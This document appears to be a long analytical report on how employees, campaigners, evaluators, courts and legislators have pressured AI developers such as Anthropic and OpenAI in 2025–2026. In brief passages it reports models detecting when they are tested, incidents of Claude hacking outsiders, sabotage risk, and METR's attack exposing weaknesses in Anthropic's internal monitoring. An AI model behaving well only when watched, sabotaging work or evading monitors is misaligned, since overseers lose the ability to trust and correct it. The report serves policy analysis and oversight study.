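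Anthropic challenged the department in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August, a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. This ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude and barring it from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

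The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, so it could make a future version refuse tasks that the department considered essential. The majority also found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation.

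Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to stop sabotage and deception, not "honest and upfront" limits on a product's use. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition summarized in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three other major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

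The direct cost to Anthropic was modest, since $200 million is little more than one day's revenue at the company's third-quarter rate, though it was a larger share of its business in February. The wider damage is harder to estimate because it includes lost sales to defense contractors and the hostility of a government that can hurt the company in other ways. Amodei couldn't know in February how far that government would go, so he took a serious risk by refusing.

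The refusal is good evidence that he will give up money for some principles, and Anthropic kept its limits even after the government punished it for them. But it doesn't show that he would hold back a model while a rival overtook Anthropic, because the company refused to let a customer use Claude in certain ways and could still train better models and sell them to everyone else.

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, published a list of ways in which Anthropic seemed to be racing, including $500 billion in deals for computing power. Amodei replied with his own list of costly decisions, among them the clash with the department, strict filters against biological misuse, and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz agrees that these were costly, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make them. One such consideration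 may be its staff, since a company that recruited people by promising to be responsible could lose some of them if it gives in.

### How much power employees have

Executives have to listen to the people who build the models, because few others can do the work. These employees see test results and shortcuts long before outsiders do. They can easily find jobs elsewhere, and OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that a mass threat to leave can overturn a board's decision.

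Employees have a harder time using this power to slow their company down, because most would lose money if they succeeded. Fortune reported that about 400 current and former employees of SpaceX, which owns xAI, had stakes worth more than $100 million each after the company went public in 2026.

Companies usually grant shares that vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. Anyone who leaves early gives up the unvested shares. Suppose an engineer has $3 million in unvested shares and thinks that objecting to a launch carries a 20% chance of dismissal, for an expected loss of $600,000. If 50 colleagues object together, and this cuts each person's chance of dismissal to 2%, the engineer's expected loss falls to $60,000. Each person therefore risks much less by objecting in a group, but somebody has to organize the group, and the first few to join take most of the risk.

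Confidentiality is another obstacle. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and threatened to cancel their vested shares if they refused. It dropped the practice after a public outcry. Anthropic promised in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use such agreements to discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. But employees of both companies still have to protect trade secrets, and the most persuasive evidence of danger is often secret.

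### A resignation and an open letter

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 after four months there. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his shares vested and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. In a post viewed more than 115 million times within days, he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030.

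Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race would have to "cut corners". He thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify going ahead. He also found it alarming that models now detect when somebody is testing them, which makes their good behavior in tests less reassuring.

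Coxon's resignation is strong evidence that he was sincere and weaker evidence that he was right. But Evan Hubinger, a more senior colleague who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), soon replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei published his call to slow down in the same month, but he gave other reasons for it, so it's unclear whether Coxon's warning influenced him.

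A resignation like this can work only once for each person. It brings enormous attention, but the company loses a worried employee and may replace him with a less worried one. There are plenty of applicants, some of whom reportedly pay more than $4,000 for coaching to get hired. Coxon may have had more influence on the public in a week than he could have had inside Anthropic in years. A safety engineer with real authority over launches could have more influence by staying.

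In February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, several hundred Google and OpenAI employees used an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, to urge their own companies to refuse the demands the department had made of Anthropic. They hoped to stop the government from exploiting each company's fear that the others would give in. This was a sensible approach to a collective action problem, because executives have less reason to expect a rival to take the contract if they know its staff are also resisting.

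The letter did not keep the companies united. Around the time Anthropic's deadline passed, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department, allowing its models to be used for all lawful purposes. Altman said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. The letter may have strengthened those limits, but it did not persuade OpenAI to refuse, which is what its signatories had asked for.

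### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, whom it later identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026). They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

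The researchers answered in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that OpenAI had given him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

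OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It said its investigation had found violations of clear policies and that its work required a high degree of trust. It didn't explain what the researchers had shared.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule about confidential information while doing useful safety work in good faith. OpenAI also has legitimate secrets, and an evaluator's visit doesn't entitle every employee to hand over any document. But OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the breach and chose the punishment, and it has published too little for anyone else to judge whether the punishment was fair.

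The dismissals could do harm even if OpenAI was right. Evaluators learn a lot from employees who can explain which test results are misleading, and those employees will be less candid if they don't know what they may discuss. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the case had already discouraged open disagreement. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

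A company could remove much of this uncertainty before an evaluator arrives. It could list the information staff must not share, let the evaluator speak privately with anyone, and agree that a person outside management will decide disputed cases.

### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53 has protected some of these employees since January 2026. It protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report that their company has violated SB 53 or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

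Employees have this protection if they make their report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with authority to investigate. If an employee sues over a dismissal and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

SB 53 also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. The developer must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and must brief its officers and directors on the reports every quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in a report. This gives directors some of the information that Caputo thought they lacked, through a channel that a chief executive can't lawfully close.

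The protection has large gaps. It doesn't cover contractors, or an engineer outside the safety teams who sees something alarming. Older California law protects almost any employee who reports a suspected crime or regulatory violation to the government or a supervisor, but a reckless launch may not break any law. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. That protection has covered Anthropic's staff since November, and they could use it if the company misled investors about its safety practices.

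SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, advocacy groups or private evaluators such as METR, so it may not help the three researchers from OpenAI, who say they were doing their ordinary work with METR rather than reporting a danger to the authorities. An employee who thinks the public should know about a danger must therefore either persuade an official to act or risk dismissal by speaking out without the law's protection.

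## Can outside groups move companies directly?

David Baron, a political economist at Stanford, uses the term "private politics" for pressure that people put on companies without going through government. His paper *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (2001) argues that activists have influence because the public might support their cause. A group with ten staff can worry a large company if customers, recruits and reporters might listen to it.

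### What a concession is worth to a company

A campaigner without formal power can still change a company's costs. Suppose a group demands something that would cost the company *C*. If the company refuses, there is a chance *q* that the campaign does it harm *H*, for example in lost customers. Conceding may also make legislators less eager to act, so let *r* be the amount by which it lowers the chance of a law that would cost the company *R*. A company that cares only about money concedes if

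*C* < *qH* + *rR*

In a hypothetical case, a group wants outside testing before every launch, which would cost the company $20 million. The group's campaign has a 30% chance of doing $40 million of harm, so avoiding it is worth $12 million. Conceding also reduces the chance of a law that would cost the company $200 million by five percentage points, which is worth another $10 million. Conceding is therefore worth $22 million, more than the testing costs, so the company concedes. Without the threat of a law, conceding would be worth only $12 million, and the company would refuse. The campaign's success depends on that threat even if the campaigners have never spoken to a legislator.

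The same pressure can't secure a long delay. Suppose the group asks the company to hold back a finished model for several months, at a cost of $2 billion, which is about eleven days of Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026. The right side is still $22 million, roughly a ninetieth of the cost. A boycott could make the delay worthwhile for the company only if *H* rose from $40 million to about $6.6 billion. The threat of a very expensive law could also be enough. If *R* were $20 billion, the company would gain by conceding if that lowered the chance of the law by at least ten percentage points. But one company's concession will rarely lower it that much, and since the law would also cover its rivals, each company would prefer that another concede.

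The rule also leaves out the possibility that a company that gives in easily will attract more demands. Baron and Diermeier, in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, model how activists choose targets and how companies try to avoid being chosen, by acting before anyone asks or by building a reputation that deters activists.

Baron (2003) advises activists choosing a target to ask whether the company really does harm and whether it has an image they can exploit. Abito, Besanko and Diermeier (2014), in *Private Politics and Public Interest*, likewise say campaigns are most likely to benefit society when the harm is serious and the company cares intensely about its reputation. Anthropic relies partly on its reputation for care to recruit staff and win customers, so a charge of recklessness hurts it more than it would hurt xAI. Campaigners may therefore have the most influence over Anthropic,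 even though other companies need the pressure more.

A company can respond to a campaign by rewording a policy, publishing more, or changing how it builds and releases models. The first takes almost no effort and the second takes some staff time, so campaigners will probably win these far more often than the third.

### Public scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, grades AI developers about twice a year. The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, using public documents and a questionnaire to the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, giving each indicator whatever weight they thought it deserved. These are some of the grades for the five American developers, with the overall score on a scale that runs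 up to 4.3:

| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's strategy and research for keeping very advanced AI under control. The reviewers called the companies' efforts in this area "entirely inadequate."

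Meta had climbed from sixth place to fourth since the winter edition. It answered the questionnaire and had published a more detailed safety framework. xAI didn't answer the questionnaire and fell from fourth to seventh. Perhaps Meta cared about its grade, but it may have wanted the new framework for legal reasons anyway. The Future of Life Institute itself notes that companies were updating their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

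Bad grades did not stop companies from weakening their most demanding promises. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. A ranking also puts little pressure on the leader when its rivals are retreating too. Anthropic kept its C+ and first place after it dropped its promise to pause.

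### Grading what the frameworks promise

In December 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, looked much more closely at the safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. For each of the 780 scores, the researchers quoted the framework, explained the score and suggested an improvement.

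Anthropic came first with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The researchers call this the "peer ceiling". It is useful to campaigners because a company can hardly call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it.

The gap between the ceiling and the median was widest for governance, where the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because the frameworks tend to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no stated way to measure them. An outsider would therefore struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

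Stelling and colleagues expect public grading to work mainly through reputation, which affects whom a company can hire and how regulators treat it. They also think detailed criticism is easier to act on than general advice. A safety manager who has wanted an internal audit for years can show the chief executive that the company scored zero and that a named competitor scored better. Outside grading may therefore be most effective when someone inside the company already agrees with it.

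### Working for the grade

A company can raise its grade by improving its safety or its paperwork, and improving the paperwork is usually easier. Stelling and colleagues score companies' written commitments and warn that these may not reflect what the companies do. In principle, a developer with the median score could triple it within weeks by copying its competitors' best clauses, without changing how it tests its models.

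The *AI Safety Index* draws on broader evidence, but some of its points are easy to earn. One indicator gives companies credit for answering a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, and another for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized. Answering the questionnaire reveals information that companies would otherwise keep to themselves, such as their whistleblowing policies, but it doesn't make a model safer. The institute presents its advice as ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort", although its advice to Anthropic includes restoring the promise to pause, which could cost billions.

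Graders could discourage gaming by rewarding things that are hard to fake, such as how many days outside testers had with a model before launch and how many flaws the company fixed after the testers found them. California's SB 53 also helps, since a large developer that copies a good clause into its framework must then comply with it or risk a penalty. Unfortunately, the same penalty gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, even though graders reward precise promises.

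### Complaints about missed promises

Some campaigns only need to check whether a company has met a published deadline. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks and to be open about outside testing. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and said a revised version would follow within three months. In May, the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, pointed out that the deadline had passed. xAI published its framework in August. The campaign may have sped up publication, but a year later reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release, so the new disclosure gave outsiders little reason to expect the company to act differently.

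Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. It called the release experimental, then published a short report about three weeks later. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, accused Google of breaking the Seoul promise. In June PauseAI supporters held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office, and in August 60 British parliamentarians signed PauseAI's open letter. Google answered that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by outside testers.

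When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published safety documents alongside the model. PauseAI could reasonably claim some credit, but Google also had legal reasons to publish promptly, because by then it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI developers and California had passed SB 53. Publishing a report on time also doesn't necessarily mean that the tests it describes are any different.

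Watchdogs can now also accuse companies of breaking the law. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity danger. The group said OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misaligned behavior that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It said it was confident it had complied, and it kept the model on sale. A more precise framework would have made the accusation much easier to prove or dismiss.

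Outside critics can sometimes get a response from a company's chief executive. Nathan Calvin's complaints about Anthropic included a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration, rather than misaligned goals, for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic had already retracted the letter. By Mowshowitz's account, Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this and two other matters better, but defended its changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy as necessary flexibility. He added that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism almost every day. Admitting mistakes was easier for him than restoring the old policy might have been.

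### Protests and boycotts

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, and Michaël Trazzi began another outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading developers did the same. Trazzi ended his strike after about a week for medical reasons. Neither company publicly agreed to anything.

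Four months later, Hassabis said at Davos that he would support a pause if everyone else paused too. By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed a similar option. These positions are close to what Trazzi had asked for, though nobody has shown that he caused them. A conditional statement is also one of the easiest concessions a company can make. The Future of Life Institute points out that no company offered to pause first, and that none defined what would start a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

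The consumer boycotts of 2026 attracted far more people. A campaign called QuitGPT began early in the year. It urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had donated $25 million to a political group supporting President Trump. In February the marketing professor Scott Galloway called for a wider boycott of technology companies, including OpenAI, over their ties to the administration. Then OpenAI reached its agreement with the Department of Defense. The data company Sensor Tower estimated that Americans removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before, while Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart.

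Sam Altman soon admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and on 2 March he said OpenAI would add explicit language against domestic surveillance of Americans. The change had substance because a contract can bind the customer. But OpenAI kept the contract, and its staff and the press had also been pressuring it.

The boycott was large for a campaign but small relative to OpenAI's business. Its organizers claimed about 1.5 million participants in early March, when ChatGPT had roughly 900 million weekly users, or about one participant for every 600 users. If a tenth of the participants had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $36 million a year. That is close to the $40 million of harm in the example above, enough to persuade OpenAI to adopt new contract language but far too little to persuade it to accept a long delay.

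Neither boycott was mainly about engineered viruses or loss of control. People can easily see why they object to a political donation or a military contract, but not whether a company cut a month of safety testing. Boycotts also move customers to a rival, as Baron's theory would predict, since private politics changes companies' competitive positions. That is useful if the rival is more careful, but it also gives the rival more money to build the next model.

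### What METR could learn with Anthropic's permission

Campaigners can spot a missing safety report more easily than a misleading one, because detecting a misleading report usually requires access to private information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, working for METR, had some of this access when they examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misaligned behavior (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic had previously rated this risk "very low", according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

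The reviewers' best guess in October was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. That reason gets weaker as new models become more capable. The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

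The reviewers also saw some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or stopped its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic checked the text. So a company will sometimes allow severe criticism it could suppress. Anthropic deserves credit for this, but the arrangement depended on its goodwill.

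On 15 October, five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR the employee-like access Amodei had promised. Six METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions. But it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

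Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November assessment but had removed nothing from the October review. The redactions were probably a result of the deeper access, which had shown the evaluators far more information that competitors could use. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

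METR's reviews have changed what Anthropic writes. After METR reviewed a February 2026 report on the danger of Claude sabotaging work, Anthropic sent METR a revised version on 3 March, and METR (2026) expected the public version to change accordingly. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that automated research posed a very low risk.

Changes in conduct are harder to find, but there is at least one example. METR's attack on Anthropic's internal monitoring exposed vulnerabilities, and METR said that Anthropic had fixed some of them.

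### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

Companies choose which outside groups to work with, and fear of harsher critics may influence that choice. *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron 2012) contrasts confrontational activists, who threaten a harmful campaign, with cooperative ones, who offer a company expertise or legitimacy. In Baron's model, a more serious confrontational threat makes companies compete harder to work with the cooperative group. PauseAI's protests could therefore make a developer more willing to work with METR, even if the two organizations do not coordinate.

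Nobody has shown that this happens in AI. METR worked with Anthropic long before the protests attracted much attention. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to use outside auditors or evaluators, so it had another reason to work with METR.

Research on other movements gives some support for a "radical flank effect", in which extreme groups change how people see moderate ones. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg reported two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants who read about a radical faction in the animal rights or climate movement became more supportive of a moderate faction, which seemed less extreme by comparison. The effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, and not from a radical agenda alone.

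Markus Ostarek and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They surveyed the same 1,415 British adults before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted a London motorway for a week in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53%, and it tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of the protests. The increase was small, and other news at the time could explain part of it.

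Radical tactics can also damage the cause. In experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that blocking roads and vandalizing property made people less supportive of the movements that did it. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because a protest can make people dislike the protesters and still make a calmer organization look reasonable. But all of these studies measured public sympathy, and a company might respond differently, especially if it feels threatened.

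AI campaigners have already faced this problem. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat from someone it believed had been associated with Stop AI, a group that blockades AI companies' offices. Stop AI said it was committed to nonviolence. Participants in the 2022 experiments read descriptions that clearly separated the radicals from the moderates, but a frightened executive may not make that distinction. If companies respond to threats by tightening security and avoiding their critics, evaluators and moderate campaigners who had no part in the threats could lose access.

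Radical groups that obey the law carry much less of this risk, and they can still make moderate demands seem modest by comparison. If one group calls for a company to shut down, the company may be more willing to agree to a $20 million testing program that another group wants.

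## Does advocacy achieve more through governments?

In the hypothetical campaign for outside testing, the company gave in only because it also feared a new law. Campaigners might do better to go straight to officials, who can compel a company to change and bind its rivals too. But companies also lobby officials, usually with more money. The fight over OpenAI's structure is a good test of this approach, because the critics had no power over the company and had to rely on two state officials who did.

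### OpenAI tries to leave its nonprofit

OpenAI's nonprofit, which raised $130.5 million in donations, controlled the for-profit arm it had created in 2019 and would receive any profits above a cap. In May 2023 Sam Altman told Congress that this structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up most of its control over the business. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation and run the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, put in $30 billion on terms that let it take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed. OpenAI's lawyers later wrote that many potential investors had stayed away because of the company's unusual governance.

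But OpenAI was still a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware, where it had incorporated, and California, where it held its charitable assets, could block the plan. A coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits and community groups set out its objections in a letter of 9 April 2025. The same month, legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees sent both attorneys general an open letter, *Not for Private Gain* (2025).

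The open letter asked them to demand an explanation from OpenAI and to stop the restructuring. It argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits everyone. Building AGI is only one way to pursue that purpose. The nonprofit would therefore defeat its purpose by giving up control of a leading AI company, because no sum of money it received in return could do as much for the mission.

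According to the letter, the attorneys general could enforce the directors' duty to the public under the old structure, but only shareholders could sue under the new one, and most of them would want more profit.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and lost a struggle to run it in 2018, was also suing to block the plan. He argued that the nonprofit he had helped fund was abandoning its purpose. Former employees filed a brief in his case supporting nonprofit control. But Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI countersued him in April.

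On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control after all. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. Ten days later its lawyers sent California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a 13-page defense of the revised plan. The newsletter Obsolete obtained the document and analyzed it in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025).

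The lawyers confirmed that the nonprofit could fire the new company's directors. They also mentioned Musk nearly twenty times and suggested that legal objections to the plan echoed those of OpenAI's competitors. The group behind the open letter replied that none of its signatories worked for a competitor and that no competitor had funded it.

The restructuring went through in October 2025, after OpenAI agreed to the conditions in its memorandum with Bonta. Musk's lawsuit had not prevented it.

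### What the critics asked for and what they got

The open letter listed six safeguards that the original plan endangered. The critics kept parts of some and lost others:

| What the critics wanted to keep | What happened |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit controls the business | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes directors but no longer runs the business directly |
| The mission comes before profit | It does on safety and security; on other questions directors balance the two |
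| Attorneys general can enforce the duty to the public | Partly, through OpenAI's agreement with California |
| Investors' profits have a cap | The revised plan dropped the cap |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | The revised plan gave the nonprofit access to the technology, apparently without ownership |

The group judged the May plan more harshly than most headlines did. It found that the plan would remove the profit caps and that the other five safeguards were still at risk. Tyler Whitmer, a member of the group, called the power to hire and fire directors "a far cry from the direct control" the nonprofit had before. SoftBank's finance chief was relaxed about the plan for the same reason, saying that from SoftBank's point of view "nothing has really changed."

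The critics won the concessions that cost investors least. OpenAI agreed to let the nonprofit choose directors, which gave up little if SoftBank didn't mind. It did not agree to keep the profit caps or to put the mission first in every decision, either of which might have cost investors billions.

Still, this easy concession may turn out to be valuable. Under the original plan, the nonprofit would have been a shareholder with a charity budget and no power to make the company hold back a model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could already delay releases in 2024, but OpenAI had granted that power itself and could presumably have revoked it. An agreement with a state official makes the power much harder to revoke.

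### Who deserves the credit?

Several groups can claim credit for OpenAI's reversal, and the timing is consistent with each claim. When several groups push at once, a campaign's counterfactual effect is the chance of success with all of them involved minus the chance without that campaign.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the nonprofit had a 70% chance of keeping its right to choose directors. Without the critics' letters the chance might have been 55%, without Musk's lawsuit 65%, and without the attorneys general's power to block the plan 10%. The three effects are then 15, 5 and 60 percentage points, which add up to 80, more than the entire 70% chance. The letters worked largely by persuading the attorneys general, so adding the effects counts some of the same success twice.

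Adding up the separate effects of each effort can also give too low a total. If the letters and the lawsuit would each have been enough to persuade the attorneys general, removing either one changes nothing, so each seems to have had no effect, even though removing both would have lost the case. A donor deciding whether to fund one more group needs to know what that group adds to the others. To judge whether the whole campaign was worth its cost, it makes more sense to ask what would have happened without any of the groups.

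Nobody can measure these chances, but the record gives some idea of them. The attorneys general almost certainly mattered most, because only they, and possibly a court, could refuse permission. They might have objected without any campaign, because overseeing charities is part of their job. But their offices are busy, and the letters gave them free legal analysis and a sign that the public cared. The critics' influence had limits, though, since Bonta did not insist on the profit caps they demanded.

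It isn't clear whether Musk helped. His lawsuit made the plan riskier for OpenAI and kept it in the news. But he also gave OpenAI an excuse to treat all the plan's critics as allies of a rival, and the nonprofits had to spend time denying that they were.

### State laws built from company promises

A legislature can bind every company, not only the one an attorney general is bargaining with. California passed SB 53 in 2025, after its governor vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047. New York has the RAISE Act, which state legislator Alex Bores co-wrote.

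Legislators took SB 53's central requirement, the published safety framework, from the companies, so they didn't have to work out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. A company that had already written a framework could hardly say that writing one was impossible. So the people who had pushed for frameworks inside companies made the law easier to pass, whether or not they meant to. The state also inherited the frameworks' vague wording.

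Companies had a say in how strict SB 53 would be. In a reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic played a key role in the bill when supporting regulation was politically dangerous, and that it had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He has an obvious interest in saying this, but legislators did remove independent audits to satisfy the bill's opponents, which fits his account.

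Calvin complains that Anthropic then became the first company to write a second, weaker document, a "frontier compliance framework", alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He says the new document has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. This is a serious omission, because Anthropic expects its models to speed up AI research inside the company, possibly before any customer can buy them. Amodei defended the document as necessary flexibility.

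Other companies have the same reason to copy it. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises encourages them to make ambitious promises to the public and modest ones to the regulator. Legislators could reduce the problem by setting some minimum safeguards themselves, but they would then have to do the difficult technical work that SB 53 left to the companies.

Congress could also preempt, or override, the state laws by passing a federal law on the same subject. President Trump has pushed for a federal framework that would replace "cumbersome" state rules (Jenkins, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). There is a reasonable case for a single national standard, since fifty different sets of rules would be expensive to follow. But if the national rules were weaker than California's, developers could have fewer obligations than they do now.

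### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026, safety advocates learned that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill that the advocates considered dangerous. Many of them had seen Anthropic as the most sympathetic of the big developers. Politico obtained the confidential text and reported on it on 16 October.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine companies and their models. If they found such a risk, they would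 have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

The draft's figures resemble those in SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, but its condition for government action is much harder to meet, mainly because the danger must be "imminent". Suppose a model has a 2% chance of helping someone release a virus that kills a million people. The expected toll is 20,000 deaths, 400 times the number in the draft. Yet officials might be unable to show that the danger was imminent until somebody had started making the virus.

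In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, proposed by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He said it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. One reason, according to Calvin, is that the draft would override significant parts of state law and seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous models. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

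A high bar for blocking models has some merit, because a government that can block them easily can also use that power against companies it dislikes. Anthropic had lost its appeal over the Defense Department's "supply chain risk" label three weeks earlier. But quick court review would offer some protection against abuse without making officials wait until a catastrophe was close.

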